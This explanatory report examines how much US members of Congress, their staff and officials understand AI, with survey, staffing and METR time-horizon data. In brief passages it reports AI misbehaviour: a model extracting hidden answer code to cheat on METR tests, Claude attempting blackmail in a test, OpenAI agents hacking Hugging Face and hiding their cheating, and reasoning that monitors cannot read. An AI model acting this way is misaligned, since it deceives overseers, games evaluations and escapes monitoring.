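# How well Washington policymakers understand AI, and why expert arguments struggle to reach them

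## Who in Washington decides on AI, and what would they need to understand?

Most of the people who make federal decisions on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States are not specialists in it. These policymakers are members of Congress, their staff, and officials in the White House and federal agencies. Researchers who build, test or study AI systems know a good deal that policymakers do not, and their arguments often fail to get across. Some of this gap in knowledge comes from the form of government. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that a representative democracy deliberately draws its legislators from many backgrounds. The American system then leaves the writing of laws to them, where a parliamentary system would rely more on civil servants.

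Two terms come up in most arguments about where AI is heading. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary so much that people disagree about whether it already exists. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that moment. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports independent researchers' objections. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. But an executive order of 29 September 2026 adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so a White House official and a safety researcher can now mean quite different things by the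 word.

### The people who decide

Congress writes the laws and oversees how the executive branch applies them. Each of its 535 voting members has a personal staff that answers only to that member and has to cover every subject the member votes on. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, told Transformer that staffers come to him for help saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no more direction than that.

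Committees do much of the detailed work on bills, and their staff have more influence than their titles suggest. Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress*, an older Harvard study that drew on more than 140 people in and around Congress, describes committee staff as the ones who judge technical information, find outside experts and make decisions on legislation. Three support agencies serve both chambers:

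- The Congressional Research Service quickly compiles research on a topic and the history of earlier bills.
- The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes and assesses new technologies.
- The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost.

In the executive branch, the president signs or vetoes bills and issues executive orders. In October 2026 President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces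 export controls, which require a government licence to sell certain goods, such as AI chips, to certain countries. BIS can issue binding rules under powers Congress has already granted, without a new vote.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January they will chair the committees and hire the larger share of committee staff.

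### One bill's route

The AI Overwatch Act, which came close to becoming law in early December 2026, shows how these people fit together. It would give Congress a say over sales of advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January to advance it. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes the version introduced in the House. A chipmaker would still apply to the Commerce Department for a licence. The department would notify congressional committees at least 30 days before it approved certain sales, and Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution. (That power is weaker than it sounds: a joint resolution needs the president's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override his veto.)

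Few bills on a subject this narrow get their own floor vote, so the supporters sought to attach theirs to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill Congress has passed every year for half a century. The White House did not endorse the result, but it added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through data centres abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Administration officials also gave technical feedback on a companion bill about chipmaking equipment.

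House and Senate leaders then agreed to attach the measures, and only Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, still had to consent. He did so on 3 December, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. The Commerce Department would then have to turn the text into licence decisions.

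All 535 members vote yes or no on a defence package that includes both the chip provisions and a pay rise for soldiers. Far fewer people need to understand the chip provisions, and they need to understand them months before the vote.

### Four kinds of knowledge

"Understanding AI" can mean at least four things, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

The most common kind of understanding comes from having used the tools. A fair test would be to ask an official what a chatbot got wrong the last time they asked it about a bill they know well. Only someone who has tried this can answer, and the answer matters for a proposal like the GUARD Act, which would require age verification for chatbot users. But a person can use a chatbot every day and learn almost nothing about how it was built.

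Policymakers would also need to understand how developers train and test models. A developer first trains a language model on a vast amount of text, then often improves it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, which is why it has driven gains in coding and mathematics but does less for work such as choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. Test scores can depend on the "harness", the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a set of puzzles known as ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that rival developers could not use, and 62.7% with a neutral one. An official who doesn't know what a harness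 is will probably believe whichever score they see first.

Policymakers would also need to know what current systems can do and how fast that is changing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, AI agents working without help could finish 46% of research tasks at the company that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own systems, so they call for some caution. The average also covers a wide range of results. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

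Finally, policymakers need to understand how a proposed rule would affect the technology. For example, a ban on selling chips to China would not by itself stop a company headquartered in Beijing from renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, since the chips never go to China. According to Kasanmascheff, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses part of the problem by requiring licences for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A separate bill, which the House has passed, would let the department require licences for the remote access itself. Many excellent AI researchers would also need to learn how these rules work, which a trade lawyer who has never used a chatbot might already know.

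Nobody needs to understand all of this as well as a researcher does. According to Transformer, the training programmes for congressional staff aim to teach them enough to know which questions to ask, which answers to distrust, and when a neutral-sounding claim reflects a political stance.

### Knowing an argument and accepting it

An official who rejects an expert's advice may still understand it. Scott Kupor, who heads the federal government's personnel office and is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, is one example. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarises a television interview in which he acknowledged the worry that people may lose control of increasingly capable systems. He also said that the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims for itself. Yet he opposed a broad slowdown, arguing that rival countries would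 carry on regardless. He may be wrong about the rivals, but a lecture on how AI systems escape control would not answer his objection, which depends on what those countries would do.

Specialists who would do well on any test of AI knowledge split in the same way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people, or someone or something overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and adds that even his own circle mostly expects such extreme risks to be years away, not months. The technology writer Ramez Naam, who wrote *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, knows the forecasts and their data in detail and thinks they badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

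If a pollster asked Christiano and Naam a typical survey question, such as how worried they are about advanced AI, Christiano would say very and Naam would presumably say much less. A member of Congress who has seen one alarming film would also say very, and one who has never thought about AI would say not at all. The survey would group Christiano with the filmgoer and Naam with the member who has never thought about it. Such answers measure opinion, and sometimes only how prominent a subject has become. An NBC exit poll in November, which Lau and colleagues cite, found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That is politically important, but it doesn't measure what those voters know. Measuring knowledge requires questions with right answers, like the one about the two puzzle scores.

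A policymaker may also accept an argument and still have reasons not to act on it. Several Democrats have proposed a special committee to coordinate work on AI, which is now spread over many panels. According to Semafor reporting cited by Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Better briefings on AI would do little to change their interest in protecting those jurisdictions.

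Sometimes policymakers lack evidence. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that development at the AI company Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary. A senator who withholds judgement on the finding is missing the same evidence as nearly every expert outside the company.

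### How quickly the knowledge expires

METR also produces the best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities change. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), partly because older tests were becoming too easy too quickly to compare models over time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's "time horizon". A two-hour horizon means that the model has about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take skilled professionals two hours, not that the model itself works for two hours.

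The six values below start with the model that led at the beginning of 2025. Three come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The others come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information.

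| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 (OpenAI) | released December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | released August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | measured December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | released February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | measured May 2026 | about 16 hours | Marcus |
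| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | measured November 2026 | about a work week | Faisal |

If a work week is 40 hours, an official who learned the record in January 2025 and never updated it would now be off by a factor of about 60. The record was just under five hours when the House committee voted on the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026, and roughly eight times as long by the time Scott gave his consent in December.

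Those multiples are rough. METR enlarged its set of tasks and corrected a calculation error along the way, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May METR warned that its tasks at the time could not give reliable values above 16 hours. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added longer tasks. In June METR (2026) also found that its result for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

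A bigger caveat is that METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's working day. The 50% success bar is also low, as Marcus complains. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls from nearly five hours at 50% to 27 minutes at 80%. Naam calculates that in work inside AI companies, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's own figures show its agents succeeding about half the time on research tasks of two to four hours, a tenth or less of the work week on METR's chart.

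Even so, OpenAI's success rate on those tasks doubled in seven months, so a briefing based on either measure would have been out of date within the year. The caveats have stayed useful for much longer. An official who learned in 2025 that the chart covers mostly software tasks, at a 50% success rate, could still use that knowledge to read the latest version.

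## How much do members of Congress and their staff know about AI?

Most congressional aides now seem to use chatbots, many senior members rarely use them, and only a small minority of members have spoken in public as though they take AGI seriously. There is much less evidence about whether any of these people could explain how a developer trains a model or predict what a proposed rule would do. Reporters, pollsters and advocates have mostly recorded what policymakers say about themselves, and people can both overestimate and underestimate their own knowledge.

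### Use of the tools

In September 2026 more than two dozen members of Congress and state governors told reporters that they had never or rarely used AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) names several who have a good deal of power over the subject. Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, answered "Heavens no". James Risch, who chairs the Foreign Relations Committee, does not use it either. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee and presumably in line to chair it in January, didn't think he had ever used AI. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, said she needed a "primer on AI".

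The interviews show that some powerful people don't use AI, but not how common this is. Reporters on a story like this speak to whoever will stop and answer, and the two dozen people interviewed, who included governors, represent at most about one in twenty members of Congress. One Republican senator, speaking anonymously, said the number of colleagues who use AI was "not very high". John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who uses it for everything, could not believe that any senator didn't. Both were presumably guessing from the people they know. Age also explains less than the headline suggests. Bobby Scott, who is 79, uses AI every day, and Don Beyer, 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who was in his fifties, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it.

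It is also unclear what counts as use. Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island didn't think he used AI, except that a Google search "kicks off an AI thing". Maxine Waters of California could not remember whether she had used it. Tim Kaine of Virginia had not used it intentionally, but he knew that a tool for summarising his email chains often makes mistakes. A survey would probably count Kaine as a non-user, although he can say what an AI system gets wrong and some daily users could not.

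Pallone later argued in a statement that nobody needs to take heroin to know the law should control it. His argument is stronger on whether to regulate AI than on how. Drug regulators read clinical trials instead of taking the drugs, and a member who avoids chatbots would need similar evidence, such as independent safety test results. Kaine says he has read a lot about AI, which may help him more than an hour with a chatbot would.

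Penta Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that six in ten said they used AI at least once a day, most often for background research (42%) and for writing and editing (40%). AI informs the perspective of 27% on a topic, by their own account, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. More Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%) used AI daily, and 13% of Democrats said they didn't use it in their daily work at all, compared with 5% of Republicans.

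Penta's results are consistent with the interviews because most of the answers come from staff and officials. Even if all 535 members of Congress had taken part, they would have made up only about a quarter of the sample. Respondents also reported their own AI use, and Axios does not explain how Penta recruited them or how many people declined. People who like AI may well be more willing to answer questions about it. The rise from 17% to 27% is probably more reliable than either figure, provided that Penta recruited the same way both years.

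AI use sometimes differs within a single office. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, which draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, reports that Representative Cleo Fields does not use AI at all. His 22-year-old press secretary, Sydney Broome, estimates that it saves her three or four hours a week. Before a town hall in an unfamiliar city, she had Claude list the local television stations, newspapers and reporters.

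Other aides use AI much more extensively. One Republican aide gave Claude years of his text messages and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. Another said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help write the members' questions. An aide to Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of a defence bill amendment, with the time stamp still in it. Most people the Post interviewed did not know the House or Senate rules on using AI.

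This kind of use does teach people that chatbots make mistakes. Many aides told The Washington Post that the tools sometimes invent bills, and Senator Tommy Tuberville, who talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives, knows that its answers may be wrong. But using a chatbot to find a reporter's email address doesn't teach anyone how reinforcement learning works. Senator Cory Booker told NOTUS that he uses chatbots where he once used Google (*Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant*), and someone who uses them only in that way could easily conclude that AI is just a better search engine.

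Even keen AI users in the Senate work with tools well behind the ones Congress is debating. NPR obtained a message that the sergeant at arms, who oversees the chamber's cybersecurity, sent to staff in the spring (*As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, 2026). It allows three chat tools: Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to FedScoop, each employee can have one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The sergeant at arms had not authorised any agents, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which carry out whole tasks on a user's computer. Agents are the systems whose time horizons METR measures, and the kind behind the break-ins and escapes that senators now hold hearings about.

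Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, complained to NPR that lawmakers were writing rules for tools many of them had never used, and called the security argument a pretext. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, took the risk of leaked data more seriously, but didn't think it was the best reason for refusing approval. A senator's aide can still try an agent at home, so the restriction doesn't prove that anyone is ignorant, but it does mean that learning about agents takes personal time and probably personal money.

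### Basic facts about how AI works

There is little evidence about the second kind of knowledge, how developers build and test models, and most of it is anecdotal. A trainer of congressional staff interviewed by AEI, the think tank where Kosar works, starts her sessions by explaining what a large language model is and how to ask it a good question. She says many staff have fallen behind because they are busy. A beginners' course attracts beginners, so her account is better evidence of what some aides need than of what the average aide knows.

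Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for strong AI safety laws. In 2025 he wrote that the group had held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. It met most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter, for half an hour. He found it "humbling and startling" how many had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks, or had never heard the case made calmly and simply enough for them to want to consider it.

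An aide who has never heard of a risk lacks information, but one who has heard the case and didn't want to consider it may simply have found it weak. Green-Lowe doesn't say how many aides were in each group, so his account can't support a percentage. He was also appealing for money, with about 30 days left before his organisation would have to close, which gave him a strong incentive to portray aides as badly needing his help. His account is still useful because few people have sat through 400 such meetings. It supports the claim that in 2024 and early 2025 some aides responsible for AI had not encountered the basic argument about catastrophic risk.

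An older survey gives percentages, but for officials outside Washington. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of elected officials from counties, cities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves. About 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI in their position, and 30% felt adequately informed. On several questions about AI's effects, such as whether it would make a great power war more likely, at least a fifth said they didn't know.

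Local officials' support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74% between the survey's waves, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Officials evidently did not need to feel informed before supporting regulation. The same could easily happen in Congress, where a dramatic product or accident can change opinions in a week. Otherwise, the survey is a poor guide to Washington. Most of the local officials (57%) thought it unlikely that they would have to make AI policy in the next few years, so they had little reason to prepare. Members of Congress, by contrast, can ask committee staff and the Congressional Research Service. The second wave is also more than three years old, and it measured confidence. An official who has read enough to see how complicated the subject is may report feeling less informed than one who has read a single article.

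None of these results comes from a question with a right answer. Penta, the reporters, and Hatz and colleagues asked people about their habits, confidence or opinions. An estimate by ControlAI, a campaign group, of how familiar British parliamentarians are with AI isn't based on a test of knowledge either. It is unclear whether anyone has given members of Congress or their aides a proper test. Politicians would have little reason to take one, since opponents could use a leaked score in attack adverts, so a useful test would probably have to be anonymous and start with staff. Hatz and colleagues suggest that future surveys find out which parts of the subject officials feel least prepared for, and track their competence over time.

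### Awareness of advanced AI

One audit used AI to try to cover every member of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored each member on how seriously they take AGI, how much they worry about AI as a risk to humanity as a whole, and how much they see AI as a contest with China.

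Roughly 20 members were classed as taking AGI seriously. For 151 others, more than a quarter of Congress, Claude found no substantial quotes about AI. There was no obvious partisan split on AGI. The published list names 10 Republicans, 10 Democrats and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats. The parties differ more in what worries them. Six of the 10 Republicans are listed with a note that they are not, or not necessarily, concerned about safety, mostly because they talk about competition with China. Only one of the other 11 members has a similar note.

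The auditor checked many of the quotes and found that very few were made up, but warned that the scores were noisy. A different model or differently worded instructions might well produce a somewhat different list.

The AGI scale gives higher scores for agreement, so even perfect scores would not measure knowledge. An informed sceptic such as Naam would probably score as low as a member of Congress who had never heard of AGI.

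Some of the classifications also look doubtful given the quotes cited for them. Eric Burlison, a Republican representative from Missouri, is on the list because he called AI "likely to become one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century". Someone who expected AI to matter only about as much as the internet could say the same. The case for including Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, is much stronger because he names AGI and explains it as machine cognition at or above the human level.

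The audit's entry for Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, has the opposite problem. It lists her as taking AGI seriously but not being concerned about safety, and notes that she mostly fears losing a race to China. In the quote beside her name, she compares AI to nuclear weapons and asks who should use it and under what rules. She doesn't mention China or AGI there, and her question about rules for a dangerous technology sounds much like concern about safety. GPT-4o may have had other statements that fit the label better, but a careful reader with only the published quote could reach the opposite conclusion on both AGI and safety.

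The audit's best evidence of members' knowledge comes from their biographies rather than their scores. Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, is a physicist who programmed neural networks at a national laboratory in the 1990s. Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Beyer has studied machine learning while in Congress. All three are among the members most concerned about safety, but three Democrats are far too few to show that technical knowledge leads to concern. Their party, or whatever drew them to the subject, could also explain it.

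Silence is even harder to interpret, because a member with no public quotes may know nothing about AI, or may work on other subjects and leave it to colleagues. Some learning also happens in private. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with technology executives and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that the Senate never released a full record of what senators heard. Sanders planned another private briefing, open to both parties, for 16 September 2026. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. A web search would not show what any particular senator learned from such a meeting.

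A quote can also make a member seem to know more about AI than they do, because aides write many of the words that members speak, increasingly with chatbots. Claude may have written some of the statements it collected.

### What hearings can and cannot prove

Clips of members fumbling a question about technology travel widely, and it is easy to treat them as proof that Congress is clueless. A House hearing on AI and China in June 2025 is a good reason not to. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, played a film clip of what he described as a rogue AI army and said it came from *The Matrix*. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, says that it did not, and was appalled. But Krishnamoorthi also announced a bill to require that AGI be aligned with human values, meaning that it should reliably act in accordance with them.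 Someone who saw only the clip would think he knew nothing, and someone who read only about the bill would put him ahead of most of Congress. (As thezvi points out, nobody yet knows how to meet the bill's requirement.)

People share the worst 30 seconds of a hearing and leave out the two competent hours around it. A bad question may also be the mistake of an aide, or now a chatbot, rather than the member. And members sometimes ask very simple questions to get an answer on the record in words voters can follow.

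Coverage of good questions from members of Congress is also selective. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* selected the most striking remarks from the June 2025 hearing and judged that such awareness would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. thezvi, who reviewed the hearing member by member, agreed that some questions were excellent but found that most of the talk was rhetoric about beating China. Both descriptions seem fair. The hearing is still a useful starting point because lawmakers met again to discuss the dangers of AI in April and September 2026.

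| Date | Member | What the member raised | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Neal Dunn (Republican) | A test in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer | thezvi |
| June 2025 | Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | The risks of AI systems that do AI research | Transformer |
| June 2025 | Jill Tokuda (Democrat) | Whether a country could lose control of a superintelligence | Transformer |
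| April 2026 | John McGuire (Republican) | Whether an AI system's moral views could stop the military from using lethal force | Office of Rep. Dave Min |
| April 2026 | Eli Crane (Republican) | Whether the AI race might end in humanity's destruction | Office of Rep. Dave Min |
| September 2026 | Andy Kim (Democrat) | How many incidents with AI agents nobody reports | Liu |
| September 2026 | Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | How soon AI systems will communicate in ways people can't follow | Liu |

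The April event was a roundtable held by a House Oversight subcommittee. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a discussion of chatbots and government data, fake pornography, energy use and the end of the world. Many members worried about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently restricted to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Burlison compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. His comments are not much evidence for the audit's view that he takes AGI seriously. If anything, the questions were less technical than those of the year before.

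By September, members had a real event to ask about. In July, during a cybersecurity test, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used the break-in as its main example. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that the agents had spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on their tests.

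Kim's concern about unreported incidents shows more understanding than general alarm would. He had noticed that policymakers see only the cases companies disclose, so the known incidents could be a small part of the total.

Even so, the three events do not show that Congress as a whole steadily learned more about AI. They involved different committees, members and witnesses, and members choose which hearings to attend and which questions to ask. The subject also became easier to discuss. In 2025 Dunn had to refer to a laboratory experiment, while senators in 2026 could talk about a break-in that had been in the news for two months. Transformer warned at the time that Washington had seemed similarly alert in spring 2023. In the week of the June 2025 hearing, Congress was also moving towards a ten-year halt on state AI regulation.

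There are also signs of change outside the hearing rooms. In November 2026 Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could find common ground on "catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Green-Lowe said many staffers had never heard of that idea. In the same month House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*. By early December bills or drafts would have required continuous independent testing of the most advanced models, reports of incidents, and in some cases a "kill switch". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on which of these ideas could pass. Staffers need some grasp of how companies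 develop AI to draft such bills, but members can co-sponsor them without it.

The hardest thing to judge from a hearing is whether members understand how a rule would affect the technology. In June 2025 Krishnamoorthi argued for keeping the Chinese company DeepSeek's models out of the federal government, partly because DeepSeek stores users' data on servers in China. That is a good argument against using DeepSeek's own website. But anyone can download the models and run them on American computers without sending data to China, and thezvi wondered whether Krishnamoorthi knew this. There may be other reasons to ban the downloaded models, such as hidden flaws.

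Hawley knew the subject better in September, when he asked why ordinary liability law shouldn't apply to AI developers: "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that criminal statutes usually require proof of human intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. He urged senators to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. A senator with a legal education can follow that exchange while knowing very little about AI.

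The sharpest disagreement at the hearing was about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, worried that the United States would fall behind if it slowed down and China did not. Gallego, of Arizona, doubted that China's government would let AI agents operate unchecked when it restricts the internet so severely. Like Kupor's objection to a slowdown, that dispute is mostly about how a rival government would behave.

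Gallego then asked Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. The question matters because researchers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write out as they work. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months". The year before, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, in ways they could not fully understand. Gallego had identified a real problem, but about a year after researchers had. When the discussion turned to how to monitor such systems, Hobbhahn said that researchers did not have a reliable solution either.

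## Why do congressional offices have so little time and technical help?

Many congressional offices lack the staff time and in-house expertise to study subjects such as how AI agents communicate. Someone on staff usually has to read about such a subject before a senator can ask a good question about it. The average House member has about 15 staff, according to *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023). Only 8.4 of them work in Washington, one fewer than in 1977. The rest work in the member's district, mostly on constituents' problems. A limit dating from 1975 allows each member 18 permanent employees, plus up to four part-time or temporary ones. Senate offices are larger.

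Most of the Washington staff don't work on policy full time, because offices also need people to handle scheduling and press. Omar Awan estimates from payroll records, in *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, that legislative staff make up about 21% of the workforce in House members' offices, and interns and other temporary staff about 19%. If Petersen's 15 people are the permanent staff, who make up the remaining 81%, an average office has about four legislative staff. This figure is rough because it combines a 2023 head count with 2025 percentages.

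Congress's website sorts bills into more than 30 policy areas. If four staffers split them evenly, each would cover about eight, and AI would be only part of one area, "Science, Technology, Communications".

### How many hours could an aide give to AI?

Suppose a legislative assistant works 50 hours a week, or 200 hours over four weeks, and spends 60% of that time on work that can't wait, such as meetings, letters to constituents and advice on the day's votes. That leaves 80 hours. If the aide divides them equally among eight subjects, including AI, AI gets 10 hours every four weeks.

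The figure of eight subjects is an estimate based on data. The other assumptions are guesses, so it is worth checking how much they matter.

| | Overloaded aide | Typical aide | Aide whose boss cares about AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours worked in four weeks | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Share spent on urgent work | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Hours left for policy subjects | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| AI's share of those hours | one twelfth | one eighth | one quarter |
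| Hours for AI | about 4 | 10 | 25 |

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a framework for governing the most advanced models. The draft is nearly 270 pages long, according to Transformer. At three minutes a page, the typical aide in the table would need about 13.5 hours to read it once, but has only 10 hours a month for AI. Those 10 hours also have to cover meetings about AI, other AI bills and learning how the technology works.

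Chatbots can save staff time. In 2025, a Senate committee aide told the Washington Examiner about using ChatGPT to summarise agency reports of 40 or 50 pages and reading the full text only if something stood out. The aide said ChatGPT also cut the time needed to reformat a table from 15 minutes to 30 seconds.

The Congressional Research Service has been more sceptical of AI summaries. Over two years it had six language models write 3,000 summaries of bills, and fewer than 3% met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to Legis1, a political news and data service, in its account of a June 2026 hearing. Some of those models must be quite old by now, and the service needs more from a summary than an aide does when deciding whether to open a report. But the effect of an AI bill may depend on a single definition, such as how much computing power makes a model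 subject to the law, and a summary can easily leave that out.

### Young staff who leave early

House staff are also young. In a 2019 survey of House employees, 61.8% of those in members' offices were under 32, according to Roll Call's *House employee survey shows discontent with pay* (2019). Younger aides have had less time to learn how to turn knowledge of a subject into law, though they may well know more about AI than the members they work for.

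Pay figures only partly support the usual explanation that staff leave because of low pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026) puts the median pay of a legislative assistant in 2025 at $80,110 in 2026 dollars. After inflation, that is 11% more than in 2021 and 4% more than in 2001, but chiefs of staff, whose experience Congress most needs to keep, earned 14% less than in 2011. The sample includes only people who held the same job all year, which excludes anyone who quit partway through. An aide who can explain AI to a member of Congress can usually earn far more advising an AI company about Congress. According to LegiStorm's *Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review* (2026), 755 former congressional employees registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45% more than the year before.

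LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, also publishes a turnover index, which averaged 0.72 for the House and 0.29 for the Senate in 2025. A score of 0.5 means that half of an office's staff, weighted by salary, left within a year. By that definition, the average House office would have lost nearly three quarters of its staff in one year, which I would hesitate to believe without seeing the calculation.

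The gap between the two chambers is probably more reliable. Part of the House figure is also specific to 2025, when many Republican aides left for jobs in the new administration.

Hetrick (2023), in *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*, found that House staff turnover in 2022 was the second highest since at least 2001. It had fallen by 8% from the year before, after the House raised office budgets by 21% and set a minimum salary of $45,000. The extra money seems to have reduced turnover only slightly.

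Turnover matters a great deal when an aide has only 10 hours a month for AI. Someone who leaves after two years has spent about 240 hours on it, or less than five 50-hour weeks, and the successor may start from nothing. Awan (2026), in *Testimony of Omar Awan*, told a House subcommittee that each office sets its own pay and staffing year by year, with no shared benchmark for a sustainable office. He spent more than 22 years in House administration and now runs a business that analyses this kind of data, so he stands to gain if the House wants more of it.

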